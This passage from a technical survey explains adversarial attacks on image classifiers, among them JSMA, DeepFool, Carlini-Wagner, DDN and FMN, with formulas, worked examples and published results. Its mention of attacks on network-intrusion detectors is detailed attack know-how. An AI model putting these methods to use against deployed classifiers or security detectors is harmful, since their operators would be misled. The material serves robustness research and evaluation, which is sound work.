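|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| p₂ | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| p₃ | 3 | −3 | 9 |
| p₁ and p₂ | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |
| p₁ and p₃ | 8 | −2.9 | 23.2 |
| p₂ and p₃ | 2.5 | −9 | 22.5 |

An attack that scored pixels individually would choose p₃ and then have nothing left to choose, because p₁ and p₂ each score zero on their own. The pair search chooses those two pixels first.

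Larger groups would make the conditions even easier to satisfy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A digit image has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 80 million groups of three.

### Logits or probabilities

Papernot and colleagues use the logits for the outputs F in these formulas, rather than the final probabilities, because softmax produces extreme derivatives. If the target's logit is 14 below the leading one, the target's probability is about 0.0000008, and raising its logit by 1 adds little more than a millionth. If the two logits are level and far ahead of the rest, the same rise takes the target's probability from 0.50 to 0.73. Measured in logits, the pixel that caused the rise has the same effect in both cases.

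The choice between probabilities and logits also determines whether the condition on β adds anything to the condition on α. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the other classes lose exactly what the target gains, and β = −α for every pixel. The score becomes α², every pixel with a positive α passes, and the best pair is the two pixels with the largest α. The attacker then needs only the gradient of the target's probability. The whole table and the search over pairs make a difference only with logits, which have no fixed sum. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, justify the pair search by the strictness of the single-pixel conditions, but they write those conditions with probabilities, for which the justification does not hold.

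Using logits also has a weakness, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The sum β counts a change in any class equally, even if the model has no chance of predicting that class. Raising a class's logit from −100 to −90, for example, leaves its probability near zero. Yet if brightening a pixel would add 10 to the target's logit and 15 to that of the least likely class, β is positive and JSMA rejects the pixel. Carlini and Wagner find it "perhaps surprising" that the logit version works at all.

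Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) make the same criticism in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, using a different example. An image has probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for three classes and 0 for the rest, and the attacker wants the second class. Only the first class ranks higher, and its logit is just 0.02 larger. Changing the pixel that the attack rejects in Carlini and Wagner's example would immediately put the second class ahead. Combey and colleagues weight each rival class's slope by its probability, which brings the score closer to an ordinary loss gradient.

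Two groups have compared the versions directly. The table gives the average number of pixels changed.

| Comparison | Images | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, random target | MNIST | 56 | 45 |
| Carlini and Wagner, random target | CIFAR-10 | 58 | 110 |
| Carlini and Wagner, easiest target | MNIST | 20 | 17 |
| Carlini and Wagner, easiest target | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 25 |
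| Wiyatno and Xu, easiest target | MNIST | 52.0 | 17.9 |
| Wiyatno and Xu, easiest target | CIFAR-10 | 42.2 | 15.5 |

On digits, the attack works better with probabilities every time, contrary to the original paper's advice. On colour images, the two groups disagree. They attacked different networks, and Wiyatno and Xu had retrained theirs on the probabilities of an earlier copy, though they found that this made little difference to the attack. When a network is so confident that its probabilities round to 0 and 1, the logit version has one clear advantage because it still has slopes to work with.

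### The algorithm

The attacker chooses a target label t and sets two parameters. The maximum distortion Υ is the largest percentage of pixels the attack may change, and θ is the amount added to each chosen pixel. For a digit, the steps are these:

1. Put all 784 pixels in the search set. Set the maximum number of rounds to 784 × Υ / 200, rounded down, since each round changes two pixels.
2. Calculate the forward derivative at the current image.
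3. Score every pair of pixels in the search set and pick the pair with the highest score.
4. Add θ to both pixels, keeping them between 0 and 1.
5. Remove either pixel from the search set if it has reached 0 or 1.
6. Stop if the network now gives the label t, if the rounds have run out, or if the search set is empty. Otherwise return to step 2.

Papernot and colleagues set the limit Υ to 14.5%. This allows 784 × 14.5 / 200 = 56.84 rounds, rounded down to 56, which change at most 112 of the 784 pixels, or 14.29%. They found that a higher limit hardly raised the success rate, and that participants in their human study could usually still read the digits at distortions up to 14.5%.

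Papernot and co-authors set θ to +1, which turns a pixel fully white in one step, whatever its value was. The attack changed more pixels when it used smaller steps or darkened pixels instead. Wiyatno and Xu later also found that, in several versions of the attack, steps of 0.1 changed more pixels but gave a smaller L2 distance.

With θ = +1, the attack turns each chosen pixel white and permanently removes it from the search set, so it cannot reverse a change that stops helping in later rounds. Because the search is greedy, it can change more pixels than necessary. Papernot and colleagues point out that an attacker who cares about a single image could improve the result by adjusting the perturbation by hand afterwards.

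The derivative is also a less reliable guide to the effect of such a large step, which can take a pixel all the way from black to white. Recalculating the table after every pair corrects for earlier errors but cannot prevent new ones. Combey and colleagues note that the saliency map scores a pixel by its slope alone, even though a pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1 and a black pixel can rise by 1. The published algorithm can even choose pixels that are already white, which wastes half a round. CleverHans removes those pixels from the search set before it starts.

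### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. This version has two convolutional layers, each followed by a pooling layer that shrinks the result, then a layer of 500 units and an output for each of the ten digits. After training on MNIST, it labelled 99.41% of the test images correctly.

Papernot and co-authors began with ten images, one of each digit, and set no limit on how many pixels the attack could change. The attack reached all nine wrong labels from each image, 90 combinations in all. The easiest required changing two pixels (0.26% of the image) in one round, and the hardest required changing 108 pixels (13.78%) over 54 rounds. Darkening pixels also succeeded in all 90 cases.

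The main experiment used 10,000 images from each of MNIST's training, validation and test sets. The attack tried all nine wrong labels for each image, for a total of 90,000 attempts per set and 270,000 overall. It used Υ = 14.5% and θ = +1.

| Result | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 97.05% | 97.19% | 97.05% |
| Pixels changed, all attempts | 4.45% | 4.41% | 4.45% |
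| Pixels changed, successes only | 4.03% | 4.01% | 4.03% |

Overall, 97.10% of attempts succeeded, and successful ones changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 pixels over 16 of the 56 rounds allowed. Whether the network had seen the original image in training made no difference. Each attempt took less than a second on a machine with a graphics processor, and most of that time went to turning the forward derivative into a saliency map. The attack does not need special hardware for images this small. Combey and colleagues report that CleverHans produced nine adversarial digits in two seconds on a laptop with two processor cores.

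The 97% is a rate per attempt, and the attempts include difficult targets as often as easy ones. This is a strict measure, because an attacker who would accept any wrong label could try all nine and keep the easiest. The figures also depend on the network. When Carlini and Wagner ran the logit version on their own MNIST network, without a limit on the number of pixels, the attack changed 56 pixels on average to reach a random target, instead of 32. With the hardest target for each image, it succeeded on 98% of images and changed 180 pixels on average, well above the 112 that Papernot and colleagues allowed.

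Darkening did much worse under the limit than the first ten images had suggested. In 9,000 attempts it succeeded 64.7% of the time, with 3.62% of the pixels changed. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels removes information that a network needs to recognise any class. Another reason may be that most of an MNIST image is already black, so an attacker who can only darken has few pixels to change. Darkening worked well when any wrong label would do. Wiyatno and Xu set no limit on the number of pixels, counted only the easiest target, and succeeded with the logit version on 99.1% of digits.

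Papernot and colleagues also ran the attack on a completely black image to make the classifier see each digit in turn. A person can clearly recognise the digit in the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5, and Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that the saliency map finds pixels relevant to the class. Carlini and Wagner ran the same test with their own attack, which needs fewer pixels, and none of their digits was recognisable. The recognisable shapes may therefore be partly a result of JSMA changing more pixels than necessary.

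### Which digits resist

The attack failed in 2.9% of attempts, nearly 8,000 in total, and the failure rate depended on the source and target digits. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to move to another label, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. The source-target pairs with low success rates also required changing the most pixels when the attack succeeded.

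Papernot and colleagues followed the class probabilities during the attacks to find out why. In difficult combinations, the attack needed more pixels to get the image out of its original class, but from there it reached the target with about as many pixels as in easy combinations. They connect this with the network's confidence, which is higher for some digits than for others. Confidence can explain why a 0 is harder to move out of its class than a 7, but not why the same 0 becomes an 8 more easily than a 1. There it probably matters that the attack only adds white, since added strokes can make a digit more like an 8 but rarely more like a 1.

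To compare combinations by a single number, they defined the hardness of moving from source class s to target class t:

H(s, t) = ∫ d(s, t, τ) dτ

Here τ is a success rate and d is the average share of pixels changed when the attack reaches that rate. In practice they ran the attack with nine different limits, from 0.3% of the pixels (one round) to 38.3% (150 rounds), and made 9,000 adversarial images at each. Every limit gives one pair of values, τ and d, and the integral becomes a sum of trapezoids:

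H(s, t) ≈ Σ (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ) × (dₖ + dₖ₊₁) / 2

Suppose three limits give success rates of 20%, 60% and 100% for one combination, with 1%, 2% and 3% of the pixels changed. Its hardness is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.6. For a second combination, the success rates are 10%, 40% and 90%, with 2%, 5% and 8% of the pixels changed, and the hardness is 0.3 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 6.5 = 4.3.

The measure is flawed because it adds up only over the success rates that the attack reaches. If a third combination changed the same 2%, 5% and 8% of the pixels but succeeded only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, its hardness would be 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 6.5 = 1.0. It would look like the easiest of the three although it is the hardest. This probably did little harm on LeNet, where nearly all attempts succeed well below the highest limit, but it could reverse the ranking on a network that resists the attack.

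Hardness also comes too late to warn anyone, because it takes thousands of attacks to calculate. A defender would rather know in advance which images are vulnerable. Papernot and colleagues tried several complicated predictors and found that a simple one was accurate enough. They call it the adversarial distance from an image x to a target t:

A(x, t) = 1 − (number of non-zero entries in the saliency map) / (number of entries)

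The distance uses the saliency map from the first round, before the image has changed. If 76,734 of a digit's 306,936 pixel pairs score above zero, the distance is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. When the distance is near 1, hardly any pair would move the image towards the target, so the attack should be difficult. Averaged over 1,000 images, the distances show a pattern across the digits that resembles the hardness values. Papernot and colleagues compare the two by eye and give no correlation.

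They also propose the smallest adversarial distance over many images and targets as a measure of a whole network's robustness. This measure may be unreliable because the distance formula counts how many pairs would help but ignores how much each would help. A single strong pair can change a label, as the two-pixel success on the first ten images shows. Gradient masking would also distort the measure, because a network whose gradients are all zero has a distance of 1 everywhere, the best possible score.

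### From digits to photographs

Papernot and colleagues wrote that they had "no reason to believe" the method would do badly on larger networks, since AlexNet and GoogLeNet rely heavily on the same kind of convolutional layer as LeNet. This is a fair argument that the derivatives will exist and carry useful information, but it leaves out the computation needed to score pairs of pixel values, which grows with the square of the number of values. Colour images make the problem worse because the attack treats each pixel's red, green and blue values as three separate inputs.

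| Image | Values | Pairs | Memory for one table of pair scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 | 784 | 306,936 | 2.5 MB |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 4.7 million | 38 MB |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 11.3 billion | 91 GB |
| ImageNet, 299 × 299, colour | 268,203 | 36 billion | 288 GB |

The last column assumes four bytes per score and the layout that CleverHans uses, a square table with a row and a column for every value, so each pair appears twice. The program needs such a table for every image it attacks and refills it in every round. A photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has about 117,000 times as many pairs as a digit. It also needs more rounds, because a limit of 14.5% would allow 19,444 instead of 56. Each round takes 1,000 backward passes instead of 10, one for each class.

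Carlini and Wagner ran into this when they compared JSMA with their own attacks. Even after making the CleverHans version 50 times faster, they could not run it against Inception v3, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. They estimated the work at 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) operations per round, counting each pair in both orders. When they dropped the pair search and scored single pixels, the success rate fell "dramatically", though they give no figure. They therefore listed JSMA in their results as failing on every ImageNet image, with both logits and probabilities.

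The 0% means that the attack needed too much computation to run as designed, not that it was tried and failed. The version that uses probabilities can avoid most of that computation, because the best pair is always the two pixels with the largest α, which can be found with one gradient and a sort. Carlini and Wagner do not report trying this. With logits, the sum rule gives no such exact shortcut, but an attacker could shortlist the 1,000 most promising values and score only the pairs among them. That would be 499,500 pairs per round, not many more than for a digit, though this does not show how often the attack would succeed on photographs.

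JSMA remains hard to run on large images, even with better hardware. In *FastJSMA*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran an untargeted version on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The attack took 12 milliseconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 61 milliseconds on CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size but fall into 100 classes. It ran out of memory on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Serban and colleagues also list the computing resources needed for large images as an important limitation.

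The claim about larger networks therefore remains open for the saliency map itself, but fails for the algorithm as published. The attack can work on colour images and on networks other than LeNet. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner reached every target they tried, and the logit version took 58 changes to reach a random target. Large inputs stop the attack, but it remains practical on small ones. Papernot and colleagues thought that changing few values would be most useful for inputs such as malware files, which are harder to alter than images. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) still includes JSMA among its attacks on network-intrusion detectors, which look for malicious traffic. For a traffic record with 80 features, the attack would have only 3,160 pairs of features to score.

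## Attacks that search for the smallest change

JSMA is designed to change few pixels, but it cannot undo a change that later proves unnecessary. Most other minimum-norm attacks can change every pixel and repeatedly revise the whole perturbation to make it smaller, usually in L2 and sometimes in L-infinity. The requirement that the label be wrong is hard to optimize directly because a label either changes or stays the same, so it has no useful derivative. The attacker therefore needs a smooth substitute for this requirement.

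### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the requirement with a penalty. For an image x and a target label t, they solved this problem:

minimise c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here L is the loss for the target label, and the constant c sets how much size matters compared with loss. If c is too large, the perturbation stays so small that the image keeps its old label. If c is too small, the search goes on lowering the loss long after the label has changed, and the perturbation ends up larger than necessary. The attacker therefore wants the largest c that still produces the target label. (The paper asks for the smallest, which looks like a slip.)

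Szegedy and colleagues ran L-BFGS for each value of c. This optimiser estimates the curvature of a function from its last few gradients, which lets it pick better steps than it could from the current gradient alone. Their version also keeps pixel values within the allowed range. The procedure would find the exact smallest perturbation if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss is not, so it finds an approximation.

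The method is slow because it runs a complete optimisation on every image for each value of c. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that this made it impractical at the time to train networks on such images, since training needs a constant supply of them.

### DeepFool

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the smallest perturbation directly, so the constant c is unnecessary. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) applied that formula to a linear approximation of the network and repeated the step until the label changed.

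Suppose a classifier with two labels computes a score f(x) = w·x + b and chooses the label by the sign of the score. The boundary between the labels is the set of points where the score is zero. The shortest path to it runs at right angles to the boundary, which is the direction of w:

δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

This example ignores the limits on pixel values. If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input is x = (3, 1), the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8. The squared length of w is 25, so the step is −8/25 × (3, 4) = (−0.96, −1.28), and its length is 8/5 = 1.6. The new point is (2.04, −0.28), where the score is 6.12 − 1.12 − 5 = 0.

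In a network, DeepFool uses the gradient of the score at the current image in place of w. The step lands only near the boundary, so DeepFool recalculates the gradient there and steps again. With a single input, this is Newton's method for finding where a function is zero. For example, let f(x) = x² − 4, with the boundary at 2, and start from x = 3. The score is 5 and the slope is 6, so the first step goes to 3 − 5/6 ≈ 2.167. The second goes to 2.006. Further steps would get closer to 2 without crossing it, so DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02. After two steps, the total change is −0.994. Multiplying it by 1.02 gives −1.013, which takes x to 1.987, just past the boundary.

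With more than two labels, the image has a boundary with each wrong label k. DeepFool estimates the distance to each one from the scores and their gradients, where y is the original label:

distance to label k ≈ |fₖ − f_y| / ‖∇fₖ − ∇f_y‖

It then steps towards the nearest boundary and repeats the comparison at the new image. The nearest boundary may not belong to the label with the second-highest score. For example, if a label's score is 2 below the top score and the gradient difference has length 1, its boundary is about 2 away. If another label's score is 6 below the top but the gradient difference has length 5, its boundary is only about 1.2 away.

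The same idea works for other measures of size. For L-infinity, the attack divides the score gap by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries and moves every pixel by that amount. In the example above, both inputs fall by 8/(3 + 4) = 1.14, while the largest change in the L2 solution is 1.28. This is much like an FGSM step with its size calculated for each image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the three attacks by dividing the L2 size of each perturbation by the L2 size of the image. The table gives the average ratio and the time per image.

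| Network and images | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (0.51 s) | 0.035 (0.05 s) | no figure |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.80 s) | 0.047 (0.08 s) | no figure |

DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than L-BFGS in a small fraction of the time. The comparison with FGSM is less fair. FGSM limits the largest change to any pixel, so measuring perturbations by L2 puts it at a disadvantage. It also had to use a single ε for all images, large enough to make the network mislabel 90% of them.

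DeepFool is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say it may miss the smallest perturbation. Each step takes the shortest route from the current image, which may not lead to the boundary point closest to the original. The attack also ignores the limits on pixel values and accepts any wrong label. FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, corrects two of these faults. According to *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021), it takes the pixel limits into account when it projects onto the boundary, and it adds a step that pulls the image back towards the original.

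### The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalty method and asked which version of it works best. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where, for a target label t,

f = max(max Zᵢ − Z_t, −κ), with i running over all labels except t

The inner part is a targeted form of the CW loss. It equals the largest non-target logit minus the target's logit. While another label leads, f is positive and the attack searches for a perturbation that reduces it. When κ (kappa) is 0, f stops falling once the target's logit equals the largest other logit, and after that only the size of the perturbation matters. When κ is 5, f keeps falling until the target leads by 5, which produces a more confident error but requires a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for their main results.

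The two-dimensional example shows why this loss suits the task better than cross-entropy. Any sensible perturbation there points straight at the boundary, so only its length s is in question, and the score after the attack is 8 − 5s. With the margin loss, the attacker minimises

s² + c · max(8 − 5s, 0)

At c = 0.5 the minimum is at s = 1.25, which falls short of the boundary. For every c of 0.64 or more, it is at 1.6, the exact answer. With cross-entropy the second term becomes c · log(1 + exp(8 − 5s)), which never reaches zero, so increasing s always reduces it further. The minimum is then at 1.6 only if c is 1.28. At c = 10 it is at about 2.08, which is 30% too far.

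In a real network, how the loss changes during the search also matters. Carlini and Wagner measured one loss whose average gradient was 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, near the original image and one half at the closest adversarial image. A c large enough to start the search is then far too large by the end, and the attack hardly takes the size of the change into account. They compared seven losses on 1,000 random cases. For random targets on MNIST, cross-entropy and the margin between logits both succeeded every time, but the average distortion was 25% larger with cross-entropy. The margin calculated from probabilities instead of logits reached the target in only 44% of cases.

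To keep pixels valid, the attack optimises a new variable w for each pixel instead of the pixel itself:

x + δ = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. A pixel of 0.8 starts with w = 0.69, and if the optimiser raises w to 2, the pixel becomes 0.98. A pixel that is already fully black or white would need an infinite w, so the code stretches the range slightly. With the margin loss, clipping the pixels after each step gave almost the same distortion as this change of variables.

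Choosing the constant again takes most of the computation. Here c multiplies the loss, so the attacker wants the smallest c that works. In tests on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore used a binary search, raising c after a failure, lowering it after a success, and halving the interval each time. When they compared losses, they tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 steps for each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target. They used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each variable, because it was faster than plain gradient descent and gave results of the same quality. In 92% of cases, Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 of the 10,000 steps.

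Using a fixed c avoids the search, and the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) suggests doing so for speed. But the best value varies widely between images. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, ran the attack on MNIST and found best values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, the largest about 65,000 times the smallest. Networks trained to resist attack often needed larger values.

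### The L-infinity version

Replacing the L2 term with the L-infinity size gives poor results because L-infinity depends only on the largest change. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The penalty reduces only the first change, while the loss may increase the second. The second change is then the largest, so the next step reduces it while the first may grow again, and the search goes back and forth without progress.

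Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack finds a solution with all changes below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when it can no longer find one. Reaching 0.013, a typical result on CIFAR-10, takes about 41 reductions. The attack finds c by starting with a tiny value and doubling it until an attempt succeeds. A third attack in the same paper minimises L0 by using the L2 attack to identify pixels it can leave unchanged.

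### Results on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner tested the attacks on 1,000 images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using Inception v3 for ImageNet. To compare FGSM and the basic iterative method fairly, they searched for the smallest ε at which each one reached the target. The table gives the average L-infinity size of the perturbation in successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets. For ImageNet, the hardest target is the hardest of 100 random labels.

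| Target | Images | Carlini-Wagner | Iterative method | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | MNIST | 0.13 (100%) | 0.14 (100%) | 0.22 (100%) |
| Easiest | CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 (100%) | 0.0078 (100%) | 0.015 (99%) |
| Easiest | ImageNet | 0.004 (100%) | 0.004 (100%) | 0.004 (100%) |
| Random | MNIST | 0.16 (100%) | 0.19 (100%) | 0.26 (42%) |
| Random | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.029 (51%) |
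| Random | ImageNet | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| Hardest | MNIST | 0.23 (100%) | 0.26 (100%) | none (0%) |
| Hardest | CIFAR-10 | 0.019 (100%) | 0.023 (100%) | 0.34 (1%) |
| Hardest | ImageNet | 0.01 (100%) | 0.03 (98%) | none (0%) |

FGSM is adequate when any wrong label will do, but it is nearly useless for producing a chosen label on large photographs. The iterative method comes close to the Carlini-Wagner attack and does better on the easiest CIFAR-10 targets, so Carlini and Wagner's claim to find smaller perturbations "in every case" is slightly too strong. Their attack's advantage grows with difficult targets on ImageNet. A change of 0.004 there, about one brightness level out of 255, is so small that rounding pixels to whole levels can undo the attack. Carlini and Wagner count only images that still work after rounding, and they adjust pixels one at a time where necessary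 to repair an image.

In L2, the attack succeeded on every image and target. Its perturbations for random targets averaged 1.76 on MNIST, 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet. DeepFool can only compete when any wrong label counts:

| Images | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 |

This gap may be due as much to the implementation as to DeepFool itself. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version, while Rony and colleagues later used one from Foolbox, a public library of attacks. On CIFAR-10, with the same network design, Rony and colleagues found an average change of 0.18 for DeepFool and 0.15 for Carlini-Wagner. On ImageNet, again with Inception v3, DeepFool's average was smaller, at 0.38 against 0.47, though it failed on 1.5% of the images. The Carlini-Wagner figure on ImageNet was also worse than in the original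 paper, perhaps because Carlini and Wagner had tried 100 targets per image and kept the easiest. DeepFool did perform poorly on MNIST, where it failed on a quarter of the digits.

Carlini and Wagner estimate that their L2 and L-infinity attacks are about 10 times slower than the iterative method and 10 to 100 times slower than other earlier attacks. They note that no attack took more than a few minutes per image, which would hardly deter an attacker. Running time matters more to researchers who test many defences on thousands of images. The attacks soon proved useful for such testing by breaking defensive distillation, a well-regarded defence.

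### Doing without the search over c

Decoupled direction and norm (DDN), the attack that Rony and colleagues proposed, removes the penalty on size. It fixes the length of the perturbation at each step, lets the gradient choose only the direction, and then adjusts the length. The length ε starts at 1, and each round goes as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image and add a step of length α in that direction to the perturbation.
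2. If the current image already has a wrong label, reduce ε by 5%. Otherwise increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale the perturbation so that its L2 length is exactly ε.
4. Clip the pixels to their valid range and round them to 256 levels.

After the last round, the attack returns the smallest perturbation that worked. In the two-dimensional example, where the boundary is 1.6 away, ten increases take ε from 1 to 1.63 and the label changes. From then on ε moves back and forth across the boundary. Each increase followed by a decrease multiplies ε by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, which shortens the perturbation by a quarter of a percent and makes the search finer. The step is 5% because a hundred reductions of that size take ε from 1 to about 0.006, small enough to find an adversarial image that differs from the original by one brightness level in one pixel.

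The next table compares the average L2 size and the number of gradient calculations per image when any wrong label counts.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 values of c | 1.396 (54,007) | 0.154 (36,009) | 0.469 (21,309) |
| Carlini-Wagner, one fixed c | 1.592 (100) | 0.173 (91) | 0.986 (48) |
| DDN, 100 rounds | 1.456 (100) | 0.150 (100) | 0.383 (100) |
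| DDN, 1,000 rounds | 1.424 (1,000) | 0.148 (1,000) | 0.362 (1,000) |

On MNIST, DDN came within 5% of the Carlini-Wagner result while computing 1/540 as many gradients. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DDN took 10 minutes, compared with 35 hours for Carlini-Wagner, and its perturbations were smaller, but after 100 rounds the classifier still labelled 0.4% of the photographs correctly. When the attacks had to produce a chosen wrong label on CIFAR-10, the full Carlini-Wagner search found slightly smaller perturbations, averaging 0.280 against 0.287 for DDN with 1,000 rounds.

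DDN works only in L2. It forces the perturbation to an exact length at every step, which restricts the search and causes problems in other norms, especially those that favour changing few pixels. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) kept the adjustable length ε but treated it as an upper limit. Their attack, FMN, takes a gradient step and shrinks the perturbation only if it is longer than ε, as PGD does. FMN works in L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity, and it uses the CW loss instead of cross-entropy.

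FMN needs no starting value for ε. Until it finds its first adversarial image, it estimates the distance to the boundary with DeepFool's linear formula and adds it to the current size of the perturbation:

ε = ‖δ‖ + (lead of the correct label) / (size of the gradient)

In the two-dimensional example, this gives 0 + 8/5 = 1.6 immediately, whereas DDN needed ten rounds. The gradient's size is its length for L2, the sum of its entries' absolute values for L-infinity, and the largest of those values for L1. Once FMN has an adversarial image, it reduces ε by a small percentage after each success and raises it after each failure, and the percentage shrinks during the run. The perturbation therefore moves along the boundary in smaller and smaller zigzags until it settles.

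Pintor and colleagues report that FMN matches the best L2 attacks and finds smaller perturbations faster than earlier minimum-norm attacks in the other three measures. They gave every attack at least 1,000 forward passes and tuned each one's settings, which makes the comparison fairer than most. FMN's results still depend on its settings, which *HO-FMN* (2024) chooses automatically. It also starts with no limit on ε so that the attack can search more widely at first.

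Matyasko and Chau kept the penalty but adjusted its weight during the search instead of restarting the search for each value. They describe the problem as a game between two players. One changes the perturbation to minimise the sum of its size and the weighted penalty, and the other changes the weight to maximise that sum. While the classifier still labels the image correctly, the second player gains by raising the weight, which forces the first to move the image towards the decision boundary. Both players move at every step, so a single run replaces the series of runs in the Carlini-Wagner attack. The method is called primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD) because, in optimisation theory, the perturbation is the primal variable and the weight is the dual variable.

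A second version, PDPGD, handles measures that have no proper gradient. It takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then shrinks the perturbation with a separate formula, called a proximal step. For L1, the proximal step moves every entry towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero. If that amount is 0.02, a change of 0.05 becomes 0.03 and a change of 0.01 disappears. Matyasko and Chau report smaller perturbations than the best earlier attacks in all four measures, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. Like most figures in this field, these come from the method's inventors.

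*Adversarial Frontiers* proposed a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD in July 2026. This version keeps Auto-PGD's checkpoints but takes its rule for changing the budget from FMN. After a success, it moves the budget towards the best size found so far, and after a failure, it expands the budget. It scales the step size in proportion to the budget so that steps do not overshoot when the budget shrinks.

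### Why each result is an upper bound

The distance these attacks find is only an upper bound on the smallest one. The attacks follow local slopes, so they can stop at a point on the boundary that is closer to the image than its neighbours but not the closest overall. Suppose the boundary is 1.6 from the image on one side and 1.0 on the other, and the gradient at the image points to the first side. DeepFool would step that way and stop, and FMN would refine its result to 1.6 without searching the other side. Random starting points and separate runs for different target labels help, but they don't guarantee finding the smallest distance.

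A lower bound requires a proof that no adversarial image exists within some distance. Carlini and Wagner note that this is much harder, and that all the attempts they knew of in 2016 relied on approximations.

Errors in the bounds always make a network look more robust than it is, because the measured distance can only be too large. They can also change which of two networks looks more robust. DeepFool gives average ratios of 0.0027 for CaffeNet and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, which makes CaffeNet look more robust. FGSM gives 0.035 for CaffeNet and 0.047 for GoogLeNet, which reverses the order. DeepFool's figures are more trustworthy because they are smaller and therefore closer to the true values, but a better attack could reverse the order again.

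Combining several attacks, as AutoAttack does, gives a tighter upper bound on the smallest change that fools a classifier. Rony and colleagues combined three attacks on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L-infinity attacks. The average L2 distance was 2.08 with Carlini-Wagner, 1.84 with DDN and 4.96 with DeepFool. Keeping the smallest of the three distances for each image lowered the average to 1.69. When changes were limited to an L2 distance of 1.5, robust accuracy was 73.0% under Carlini-Wagner alone, 69.9% under DDN alone and 67.3% under all three.

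## Later attacks that change only a few pixels

JSMA often changes more pixels than it needs to, and later attacks succeed with fewer. L0, the number of changed pixels, has no useful gradient, and these attacks differ mainly in how they deal with that.

### Why L0 is hard to minimise

If a perturbation changes a single pixel by 0.3, its L0 size is 1. Reducing the change to 0.2, or even to 0.001, leaves L0 at 1, and L0 jumps to 0 only when the change reaches exactly 0. The slope of L0 is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump, so an attacker can't use it to choose which pixels to restore.

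L0 is also non-convex. Averaging two perturbations that each change ten pixels can produce one that changes twenty, whereas the average of two perturbations within an L2 budget always stays within it. Trying every combination would take too long, because a digit image has about 2 × 10²² sets of ten pixels. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) note in *σ-zero* that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

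If an attack changes the red, green and blue values of one pixel in a colour image, some researchers count one change and others count three. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 colour values, so different papers' figures for the same perturbation can differ by up to a factor of three.

### Removing pixels instead of adding them

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack avoids the missing gradient by leaving the optimisation to their L2 attack. It begins by allowing changes to every pixel and then rules pixels out:

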